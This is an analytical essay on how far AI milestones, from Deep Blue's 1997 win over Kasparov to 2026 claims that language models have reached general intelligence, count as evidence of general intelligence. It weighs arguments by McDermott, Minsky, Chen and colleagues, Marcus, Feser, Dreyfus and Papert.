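# Grading AI milestones by how much they show about general intelligence

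## What an AI milestone is and why its meaning is disputed

An AI milestone is a specific achievement by an AI system that people treat as a sign of progress. The usual example is the six-game chess match in New York in May 1997, in which IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, and Kasparov resigned the last game after 19 moves. Weber (1997), in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, called it the first time a machine had beaten a chess champion in a traditional match. IBM's team had prepared for eight years (University of Alberta, 1997), and Kasparov had won two earlier encounters, in 1989 and 1996. The 1997 machine could analyse 200 million positions a second.

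Some observers concluded that a machine had begun to think, or to do something close to it. In the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), the columnist Charles Krauthammer pointed to the second game. Kasparov had steered it into a closed position, where the pieces have little contact and rapid calculation helps least, but Deep Blue slowly outplayed him and won. Grandmasters who watched said they would have taken the winner for a great human player. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, already held this view in February 1996, even though Deep Blue had lost the earlier match to Kasparov. He told a reporter, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking", as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*.

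Others concluded that chess had never needed thought. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, said in the same 1996 article, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Prospect's *The next move* was harsher about the 1997 match, arguing that Deep Blue no more deserved human attributes than a storm cloud or a chainsaw does. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether people had learned that machines could think as well as the smartest humans, or that chess was not such a deep game after all.

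Before the match, many people believed that champion chess requires thought and that no machine thinks. Once a machine had played champion chess, they could not keep both beliefs. Simon still held that chess requires thought and accepted that a machine could think, while Hofstadter gave up the belief that chess requires thought. The games cannot show which of them was right, since both accepted that the machine played superbly. Specialists were no more united than the newspapers. The contents page of AAAI's 1997 workshop on the match, *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov*, lists papers titled "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

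The answer can be a matter of degree. Simon held that any computer thinks to some degree when it has a sense of where to look for an answer. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) called Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent.

### Narrow systems, general intelligence and two ways to score

McDermott credited Deep Blue with so little intelligence because it was narrow. It could win a game of chess, he wrote, but it could not recognize a chess piece, pick one up, or hold a conversation about the game it had just won. A narrow system performs well on one task or a small family of tasks, and Deep Blue is one of the purest examples.

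General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. In a machine, it is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the machine must perform. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later proposal, the "coffee test", requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* collects these definitions. In it, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that researchers dropped the physical tasks because robots kept struggling with physical objects, and AGI came to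 mean whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

According to Mitchell, the term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had pulled the field toward single tasks and away from broadly capable machines.

How general a system is and how well it performs are separate matters, a distinction Musser discusses in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and does nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but could attempt almost any question. Someone who cares mostly about breadth will rank the early language model above the calculator or the chess computer Deep Blue, while someone who cares about peak performance will do the opposite.

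A threshold test has two outcomes, pass or fail. The best-known example is the Turing test, as people usually describe it. A judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Beating the world chess champion served for decades as an informal threshold test. Krauthammer claimed that in the second game Deep Blue had passed the Turing test "for chess only". The qualification shows how awkwardly a pass mark fits a narrow system, because on the plain reading of Turing's test, a machine cannot pass it for just one subject.

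The alternative is graded credit, which scores an achievement by how much it shows about general intelligence and allows partial scores. A champion chess program might earn 2 points out of 100. A program that also explained its games, learned unfamiliar games from a rulebook and did the club's accounts would earn more. Nobody then has to decide whether the machine thinks. But "how much it shows" is ambiguous, and much of the dispute over milestones comes from that ambiguity.

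### Degree, evidence and distance

Suppose somebody gives Deep Blue 2 points out of 100. The number could mean that the machine has a fiftieth of a person's intelligence. It could mean that the win should make observers slightly more confident that the machine is generally intelligent. Or it could mean that AI researchers are a fiftieth of the way to AGI. The first is a claim about the machine, the second about what it is reasonable to believe, and the third about a field of research, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

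A system's degree of intelligence is how much intelligence it has, if intelligence comes in amounts. McDermott's "little bit" is a judgement of degree. *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, a text that circulated in May 1997, makes another when it calls the machine less "intelligent" than the stupidest person. Both judgements presuppose that a chess computer and a human being can be placed on the same scale, which is a large assumption. Degree depends only on the system. If Kasparov had refused to play, Deep Blue would have been just as intelligent, but there would have been less evidence to judge it by.

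Strength of evidence is how far an achievement should raise confidence that a system is generally intelligent. Probability theory gives it a precise form, the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In this case,

likelihood ratio = P(win | the system is generally intelligent) ÷ P(win | it is not)

The ratio multiplies an observer's prior odds on the hypothesis, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. An observer who starts at odds of 1 to 99 (a probability of 1 per cent) and sees evidence with a ratio of 10 moves to odds of 10 to 99 (about 9 per cent).

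For Deep Blue the ratio cannot be far above 1. A team had spent eight years making the machine good at chess, with special hardware and added chess knowledge, so a win was likely even if the machine had no ability outside chess. General intelligence does not make such a win likely either, since almost all people have it and almost all of them would lose to Kasparov. The things McDermott listed as beyond the machine were also direct evidence that it lacked general intelligence.

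Unlike degree, the strength of evidence depends on what the observer already knows. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes Hofstadter's 1979 speculation that only a program with general intelligence could beat anyone at chess. For someone who shared that view, a win by a machine whose workings nobody had described would have been nearly conclusive evidence of general intelligence. If an engineer then explained that the machine searched 200 million positions a second, the same win would be almost no evidence of generality, although the machine had not changed.

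The match left room for doubt even about chess strength. Krauthammer attributed Kasparov's loss in the deciding game to a memory lapse that made him play his opening moves in the wrong order. Weber reported that Kasparov had also resigned the second game in a position that later analysis showed to be a draw. The former United States champion Lev Alburt maintained that 100 grandmasters could beat the machine, and six games against one opponent could not rule that out. Dennett also gave weight to two later matches, in 2002 and 2003, in which other programs drew with Vladimir Kramnik and with Kasparov.

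An achievement can also be poor evidence for one hypothesis and fair evidence for another. Krauthammer inferred that if calculation alone could produce chess that looked like intuition, machines might in time do the same in other fields. He did not suppose that Deep Blue itself was generally intelligent, and the match is better evidence for his hypothesis about what computers could come to do than for Deep Blue's generality.

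Distance to the goal is how much work remains before general intelligence is built. In 1997, opinions differed widely on what Deep Blue's win showed about that distance. Krauthammer saw the win as a first step and thought a more general intelligence would still require perhaps decades of increases in computer speed. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, some scientists hailed the win as a landmark on the way to a machine with human-level intelligence, while the logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that computers would never reach that level, however much chess they won. McDermott noticed many people "rushing to assure us" that the victory had no bearing on the future of AI.

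Deep Blue's win arguably brought AGI no closer. Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, told a questioner that the team had put no effort into emulating human thought, and added, "It is not an artificial intelligence project in any way." The machine did not learn about its opponent as it played. Most of what IBM's team had improved, from the position-scoring rules to the store of chess knowledge, was useful for little besides chess. But the technology scholar Joanna Bryson points out in the Scientific American article that many narrow goals, including teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence. She is speaking of game-playing research in general, so her point does not show that Deep Blue itself helped. It does show why it is hard to judge at the time how much closer a win brings AGI, since that depends on what later researchers find they can reuse.

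A milestone can even lengthen the estimate of how far away general intelligence is. People who had thought champion-level chess was most of the way there learned in 1997 that a machine could play at that level without being able to hold a simple conversation.

It is consistent to hold that Deep Blue had a small amount of intelligence, that its win was weak evidence of generality, and that the project was no step toward AGI. Other combinations are just as coherent. For example, a learning program that played mediocre checkers and backgammon with the same code would not impress anyone at a tournament, but its method might still bring AGI closer than Deep Blue did.

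People who confuse these quantities argue about different things. "Deep Blue is slightly intelligent" and "Deep Blue brings us no closer to AGI" sound like opposing views, but a person can hold both. The University of Alberta article made a similar point in 1997, saying that the win was impressive but did not put anyone close to HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001*. Strictly, the definition of graded credit concerns evidence, because it refers to what an achievement shows. But a person who awards a partial grade may well mean degree, as McDermott did, or distance, as Krauthammer did when he spoke of a long way still to go.

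### The AI effect

Hofstadter's change of mind about chess fits a pattern that AI researchers had been complaining about for a quarter of a century. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote in *Machines Who Think* that every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, quotes her and adds that critics always deny that a task needs intelligence after a machine has done it, not in advance. A chronology in *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, dates her remark to 1979 and a similar one, attributed to the computer scientist Bertram Raphael, to 1971. Larry Tesler, in his online *CV*, dates his own version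 to about 1970 and says that his words, often misquoted, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." In 1996 the forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the next "arbitrary measure" after chess would be, and suggested go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. All of this is testimony, mostly from people with a stake in the field, and nobody quoted here counted cases. It also doesn't show why critics change their standard. They may be protecting human pride, or they may have learned that chess takes less thinking than it seemed to, and in either case they would say after the match that it was never thinking.

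In 2026, company leaders began to announce that AGI had arrived. On 3 September, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Within days, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Both men spoke of AGI as a threshold that had been crossed, but definitions of the term place its arrival anywhere from several years ago to some time in the future. According to Musser, the term has steered trillions of dollars of investment.

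## The case for giving narrow successes partial credit

Brockman and Huang spoke as if a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Anyone who prefers partial grades has to explain why a machine that falls well short should score above zero. McDermott gave one explanation in the 1997 essay where he called Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego gave another in Nature in February 2026, as part of their argument for a much larger claim.

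### Why blind search does not mean a score of zero

After Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, McDermott told the students in his introductory AI course that computers would not challenge the best humans for many years. Deep Blue proved him wrong a year later by beating Kasparov, and many people argued that the victory did not count. McDermott agreed with them that Deep Blue was "not actually intelligent", but he thought their argument was bad.

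He argued that Deep Blue was too narrow to have much intelligence, since he took the essence of intelligence to be breadth, the ability to react creatively to a wide variety of situations. The commentators went further, claiming that Deep Blue had no intelligence at all because it did not understand a chess position and only searched "blindly" through millions of move sequences.

McDermott answered that if unintelligent parts ruled out intelligence in Deep Blue, they would rule it out in everything else, including Kasparov. An engineer who looked inside a truly intelligent computer would find computations that seem just as blind as Deep Blue's, and the same holds for a brain. An explanation of intelligence that relies on intelligent parts leaves those parts unexplained. A real explanation must therefore end in parts that have no intelligence, such as neurons, each of which carries out hundreds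 of tiny operations a second.

People often told McDermott that grandmasters do not examine 200 million sequences a second. When he asked how they knew, they usually said that grandmasters are not aware of doing so. McDermott gave this little weight, since people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds. He did suspect that grandmasters work differently from Deep Blue, perhaps by comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions they have studied. The right position "just occurs to them", and observers call that insight. If a computer used the same method, observers would see it go through all 10,000 positions and call it blind. McDermott concluded that if the unconscious method's results are intelligent, then essentially the same results from the explicit method are intelligent too.

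This argument removes one reason for a zero but doesn't justify a higher grade, since a thermostat also consists of unintelligent parts. McDermott based his positive case on what Deep Blue could do within chess. The machine had a great deal of knowledge about its tiny subject, and chess masters could follow a log of its computations. IBM refused to show Kasparov the logs during the match, and McDermott compared reading them to bugging the hotel room where a player discusses strategy with his assistants. This is decent evidence that the machine was doing something recognizable as chess analysis. It is weaker evidence that chess analysis by itself counts as intelligence, and a grader who accepts it will probably have to give a pocket calculator a little credit too.

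McDermott therefore called Deep Blue both "not actually intelligent" and a "little bit" intelligent. Taken literally, the two descriptions conflict, but they are consistent if "intelligent" works like "rich". A man with ten dollars has some wealth, but nobody calls him rich. Deep Blue would then have some intelligence, but not enough to be called intelligent. McDermott's other phrasing fits this reading, since he denied that the machine had "much" intelligence and objected to people who said it had none. But his scale still has a threshold for calling a system intelligent, and he never said how much breadth a system needs to reach it.

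### Minsky's bags of tricks

Fifteen years earlier, *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) had made a similar argument using a real program, STUDENT, which Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1965. STUDENT solved high-school algebra problems stated in English, such as finding Bill's age from facts about his father and his father's uncle. It relied on tricks, such as the rule that "is" usually means "equals". It did not interpret the phrase "Bill's father's uncle", and only detected that it resembled "Bill's father". It had no information linking "age" and "old" to time. With a couple of hundred such tricks, it sometimes got the right answer.

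Minsky suspected that meanings are "clever bags of tricks". If he was right, STUDENT's use of tricks doesn't show that it avoided the real meanings of the words. A person can recognize three things by counting them, matching them one-to-one against a standard set, or seeing a familiar grouping. Each method is weak alone, but someone who has all of them and can switch when one fails understands what three is. Minsky also rejected the idea of a central self that does the real mental work. He thought the conscious mind gets summaries from smaller parts that "know much more about much less".

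Minsky saw no point in asking whether STUDENT "understands", but his account implies that understanding comes in degrees. The more connections an idea has to other ideas, the more it means to whoever holds it, and an idea with only one connection would mean almost nothing. STUDENT connected age to very few other ideas, while a child connects it to a great many. This supports McDermott's emphasis on breadth, which matters to intelligence on Minsky's view because a mind with many methods can try another when one fails.

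Minsky's essay also gives a reason to keep the credit small, even for feats that impress people. In 1961 James Slagle wrote a program that got an A on an MIT calculus exam using only about a hundred facts. Researchers took until around 1970 to build a robot program that could see and stack children's blocks. Minsky concluded that expert thinking is often simpler than a child's play, because play combines knowledge of shape, support, balance, time and much else. If he was right, how much people admire a skill is a poor guide to how much credit a machine should get for it.

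McDermott and Minsky were both describing the machine itself, so their arguments concern degree. McDermott also addressed distance. He expected no big breakthroughs soon and thought the field would advance through many small improvements, as computer chess had. His examples of useful but unspectacular techniques included neural networks, which he said appeared "to work some of the time". Large language models are neural networks, so one technique on his list turned out to matter far more than the rest. This supports his advice to value small results, but it also shows that even an expert can badly misjudge which of them will matter most.

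### Evidence that accumulates

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 Comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks asked how much evidence should persuade a reasonable person that a machine is generally intelligent. They work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They started from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then required enough breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth within each. To settle what counts as enough, they pointed to humans as a clear case of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as a clear case without it. They admitted that any exact threshold in between would be arbitrary.

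People do not look inside one another's heads to check for understanding. They infer it from conversation and problem-solving, and no single exchange is decisive. Chen and colleagues argued that observers should treat machines the same way, and they sorted the evidence into three levels, each more demanding than the one below:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
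- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They concluded that current large language models (LLMs) had reached the Turing-test and expert levels. They did not require the superhuman level, because hardly any human reaches it. Chen told Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the Comment, that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

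Narrow successes can add up to strong evidence of general intelligence. Suppose an observer starts at odds of 1 to 99 that a system is generally intelligent. The system then achieves three things, each ten times as probable if it is generally intelligent as if it is not. If the achievements are independent of one another under both hypotheses, the observer can multiply the three likelihood ratios. The odds become 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91 per cent.

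But suppose all three achievements came from practice on similar exam questions. After the first success, an observer would expect the others whether or not the system was general. If the later ratios shrink from 10 to 1.2, the combined ratio is 10 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 14.4, and the probability reaches only about 13 per cent. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) A long list of achievements can therefore provide little more evidence of generality than the first achievement alone.

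A harder achievement is not necessarily better evidence of general intelligence. Beating Kasparov was harder than holding an adequate conversation, but it was almost no evidence of generality. The expert level is persuasive mainly because it covers several fields. A narrow system might win an olympiad medal, but it is much less likely to also solve doctoral problems in other subjects and give sensible practical advice.

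McDermott and Chen and colleagues both reason by degrees, but about different things. McDermott's "little bit" refers to how much intelligence Deep Blue had. Chen and colleagues use their three levels to describe how confident an observer should be that a system has general intelligence, and their conclusion was a plain yes. Their argument therefore gives a narrow success at most a little credit as evidence of general intelligence, and it doesn't address whether the narrow system has a little intelligence.

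They also count different abilities. McDermott marked Deep Blue down partly because it could not pick up a chess piece. Chen and colleagues regarded movement as separable from intelligence. They cited Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and called the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objected that their own definition was anthropocentric because it referred to almost everything a human can do. His objection seems right. Chen and colleagues may leave out physical tasks, but their evidence is then for a narrower hypothesis than the one they began with.

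Other omissions are easier to defend. They did not require perfection, since humans misremember and confidently assert false things. They also did not require a system to set its own goals, and compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. When critics objected that models need far more data than children, they replied that a chess master who took ten years to achieve mastery plays as well as one who took a single year. The AI researcher François Chollet would reject that reply, because he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

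### How language models passed the Turing test

The evidence for the Turing-test level came from an experiment by another group at the same university. Its results circulated in March 2025, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported it in full. (Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist, is not related to the Comment; its co-author was Leon Bergen.) Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a human and a machine on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to pick the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be picked half the time.

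Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They tested two recent language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In some games they gave the model only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that it was human. In others they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included the older model GPT-4o, without a persona, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

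| Machine witness | Share of games in which interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the people it competed against, who convinced the interrogator in 27 per cent of those games. Hurried judging does not fully explain this, because in a follow-up with 205 participants and a fixed 15 minutes per game, interrogators picked the newer GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time and ELIZA 17 per cent.

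GPT-4.5's pass is strong evidence of human-like conversation but much weaker evidence of general intelligence. The best reason to think so is that the same model, with the same knowledge and ability to reason, scored 73 per cent and passed when given a character to play, but scored 36 per cent and failed without one. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. Jones and Bergen argued that the persona does not undermine the pass, since every program needs instructions of some kind. That is fair if the question is whether the model passed, but a change in conversational style, such as dropping slang, should not halve a measure of intelligence.

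The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they cited style and the flow of the conversation far more than knowledge. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen suggested that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, and Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models were winning by making mistakes as a human would. This weakens Chen and colleagues' case less than it might seem, because they put the Turing test at the lowest of their three levels and rely much more on the expert level.

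### Gamed tests and different processes

In *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a short reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) denied that success on behavioural tests amounts to general intelligence. Their longer version of the argument, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, published in Marcus's newsletter, first charged that recent claims of AGI depend on redefining the term, then questioned the quality of the tests. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman had reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges, and developers increasingly train models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) or on very similar material. The Nature reply also cited medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing, yet became unstable after small changes to the questions. Models that answer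 correctly without information they should need are evidently getting their answers some other way.

This is a problem for the expert level. Training on the test makes a narrow system more likely to do well, which lowers the likelihood ratio. It also makes successes depend on one another, as in the example of the exam questions. But the lower ratio can still be above 1. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote that general intelligence would presumably entail strong benchmark performance. If so, a generally intelligent system has a probability of 1 of performing strongly, and the ratio is 1 divided by the probability that a system without general intelligence does equally well. Even if half of all such systems could do it, the ratio would be 2. The result would provide no evidence only if every one of them was certain to succeed. Marcus and his co-authors showed that benchmark scores are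 insufficient evidence, but not that they are no evidence. Chen and colleagues could accept that any single test is insufficient.

Some of their other evidence is economic, including an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. These figures date from 2025 and depend on how quickly companies reorganize their work as well as on what the models can do, so they are a weak guide to any model's intelligence.

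The reply's deeper point is that similar outputs can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them and then succeeded on photographs they had never seen. Nobody concludes from this that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Marcus and his co-authors also described a comparison in which language models and humans rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

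A process that differs from the human one is not necessarily worse. McDermott said that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because it does not flap its wings. General intelligence depends on whether the process still works on unfamiliar problems. The news-source experiment also detected the difference in process through behaviour, since the confidence attached to the ratings revealed it even though the ratings alone did not. This supports using more searching tests, but not the paper's stronger claim that behavioural similarity gives "no insight" into the underlying process.

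### What it matters that engineers built the machine

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objected that Chen and colleagues had compared humans and language models as if both were black boxes to be judged by their outputs. Nobody fully understands how a human mind produces its behaviour, but language models are built systems that work by a known principle, the statistical prediction of the next piece of text. Vannacci held that this principle sufficiently explains what the models do, without reference to intelligence. On this view, establishing general intelligence in a machine would require behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

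McDermott had in effect answered this in 1997. Every working machine does what its mechanism makes it do, so a machine could meet Vannacci's requirement only while its engineers didn't understand how it worked. The requirement would also disqualify people if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, yet nobody would then conclude that humans had never been intelligent. Vannacci replies in the letter that the concept of intelligence comes from the human case, so humans qualify whatever neuroscientists discover. But if humans qualify because of where the concept comes from, knowing a machine's mechanism is no longer a reason to exclude it.

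"Predicting text" also may not explain much. It describes what developers trained the models to do, but not how a trained model solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci granted that the internal steps are hard to retrace.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the objection in the comments at Daily Nous. In principle, an enormous look-up table could store a good reply to every possible typed conversation without being intelligent, so intelligence cannot consist of good outputs. Inferring intelligence from behaviour means looking for the best explanation, and a sensible person does that using everything they know. A shopper can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but should look more closely if they know that many people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin argued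 that it is likewise not biased to accept a human's conversation as a sign of intelligence while doubting a computer's, because the observer knows how the computer came about.

The look-up table refutes any definition of intelligence by outputs alone. It is a weaker objection to using outputs as evidence of intelligence, because such a table would be larger than the visible universe, so nobody will ever encounter one. Maudlin replied that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being that large, but this assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

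His remark about background knowledge, however, exposes a weakness in the Comment. Chen and colleagues complained that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already supplied. People have good reason to do this. Almost every human has general intelligence, so an observer who meets a stranger starts close to certainty and needs hardly any evidence. The same observer starts out much less certain about a new kind of machine and so, by probability theory, should require more evidence. That would be unfair only if no amount of evidence were ever enough.

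In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) made the more sweeping argument that engineers designed language models to produce the signs of thought, so using those signs to evaluate the models is circular. He would say only that a model behaves as if it knows the law. This objection is serious for conversation, because training encourages models to sound human, but much less serious for tasks whose results somebody can check independently. Salvaggio acknowledged that code either runs or does not, and that a machine behaving as if it can code is hard to distinguish from a machine that codes. The expert level includes many tasks with checkable results, such as olympiad mathematics.

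### Whether behaviour can count at all

Vannacci allowed that a machine could in principle have general intelligence, and Maudlin was willing to weigh behaviour alongside what an observer knows about a system's origins. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, held that nothing a computer does could show that it is intelligent. Feser, a philosopher, first argued that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if a cognitive task just means one that requires intelligence. He also found the definition too broad, because an imitation of intelligence could satisfy it, much as pyrite satisfies the definition of gold as a yellow metal. His third objection was that it lists consequences of intelligence, such as skill in mathematics and language, instead of its essence. For Feser, that essence is the connected abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them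 into propositions, and reason logically from one proposition to another.

Feser then argued that computers are known to lack these abilities. A stage magician's show cannot be real magic because it relies on sleight of hand. Likewise, he argued, a computer can only simulate understanding because it responds to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. Better training can improve its answers, but only by improving the simulation. He saw this as a conceptual point about the methods computers use. He thought treating it as one hypothesis competing to explain the evidence was as silly as collecting evidence on whether the magicians Penn and Teller have supernatural powers.

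Feser is right that intelligence does not consist of good behaviour, and Chen and colleagues do switch between defining intelligence by what a system can do and treating what it does as evidence of intelligence. But their argument depends only on the second claim. People could test for gold by its weight and its behaviour in a furnace for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic structure. The tests worked because pyrite failed them. A behavioural test can likewise be useful without defining intelligence, provided that systems that merely imitate intelligence tend to fail it.

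The comparison with stage magic assumes that computation is the wrong kind of method for producing thought, as sleight of hand is for producing real magic. Everyone agrees about sleight of hand, but Minsky and McDermott disputed the claim about computation. A single neuron also responds to physical and chemical events and not to meanings. If that disqualifies a computer, Feser needs to say what a human being has in addition to neurons. He doesn't do so in the short essay, though he refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls*.

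Feser's position amounts to a prior probability of zero that any computer is intelligent. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so a gold medal, a cured disease or a thousand years of good conversation would not change his estimate. An observer who gives the hypothesis even one chance in a million has to raise that probability when supporting evidence comes in, although Deep Blue's win would hardly raise it.

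## The case that narrow successes show nothing about general intelligence

Feser's argument applies to every computer, so he would give zero both to Deep Blue and to a machine that could do any job a person can. Other critics accept that a machine might one day be generally intelligent but object to giving partial grades along the way. They think 2 points out of 100 for a chess champion is either too generous or meaningless, because great skill at one task is not a small degree of general intelligence.

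### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, named the first-step fallacy, the mistake of assuming that the rest of a task will be like its first step. Researchers in that field soon got computers to look up words and produce rough translations, and many of them thought a working system was close. Bar-Hillel wrote in 1960 that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few remaining ones were very hard. It usually takes much longer to get a computer from bad translation to good translation than to get it to translate at all.

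The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) extended the complaint to the whole field in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation. He found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had met early success and then unexpected difficulty, while pattern recognition had been difficult from the start. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an anthology of early AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus pointed out that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. The climber does get closer to the moon with every branch, but nothing he learns about climbing will help him get beyond the top of the tree.

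Dreyfus used chess to argue that AI researchers were in the climber's position. He quoted a player thinking aloud, who noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked through the moves that might exploit it. Computers could do the second step, which Dreyfus called "counting out", but he thought the noticing depended on information at the edge of awareness, which no digital computer could use. He therefore put chess in one of two areas of intelligent activity where significant progress would require an entirely different sort of computer, with the human brain as the only known prototype. Brey (2001) summarizes Dreyfus as concluding that researchers had shown computers could solve certain specific types of problems, but had provided no evidence of insight into intelligence itself.

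Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus kept asking whether computers could play chess, yes or no, when the sensible answer was "Some computers can play chess to some degree." He also arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost.

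Papert argued that Dreyfus now had two bad options. Dreyfus could dismiss the program as insignificant because it was not world champion and did not think like a human. But then the limit he had drawn for computers was beyond what most people can do, and failing to pass it hardly counted against AI researchers. Or he could admit that he had been wrong about chess, in which case his method of finding the limit was unreliable and nobody should trust it for translation or vision either.

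Papert also answered the tree comparison. He argued that nobody should judge the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk by the twelve seconds it lasted. One of their great contributions was to build an aircraft that a pilot could control instead of trying to build an inherently stable one, and spectators could not see that. Greenblatt had similarly designed his program so that programmers could easily understand and change it. A first step can therefore be real progress, but someone has to look at the method to know. This is a good answer to Dreyfus, but it raises a problem for graded credit, because a grader who looked only at the performance would have given the Wright brothers about as much credit as the man in the tree.

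Papert wrote that in a certain sense "a little intelligence is not intelligence at all but stupidity", and he thought that real intelligence would need far more knowledge than one programmer could put into one computer of the time. He took this as a reason not to draw conclusions from the failures of small programs. He also warned that a critic can always ask for more, objecting first that a program that plays well did not learn to do so, and then that a program that did learn did not learn through free conversation in English.

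The day after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, Dreyfus said on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that it had "no significance at all" for the question of whether computers would become intelligent like people. He argued that chess is completely formal and cut off from the rest of life, so a fast enough machine can win by calculation. He also denied ever having said that computers could not play chess, and explained that his 1965 remark that no program could play even amateur chess described the programs of the day. It did, but in the same report he had listed chess among the activities that needed a new kind of computer. Deep Blue was a digital computer, so he had put the limit of digital computers in the wrong place.

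He had put everyday language beyond the limit too, and language models also run on digital computers. So it is odd that people have begun citing the 1965 report as a prophecy of AI's current difficulties, as Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes. Dreyfus's 1997 position has held up better. He said on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that a robot following symbolic rules would never understand natural language, but that he saw no reason why a computer simulating the brain's neurons should not be intelligent. Language models are neural networks, though only loosely modelled on the brain, so they are not clear counterexamples to that position.

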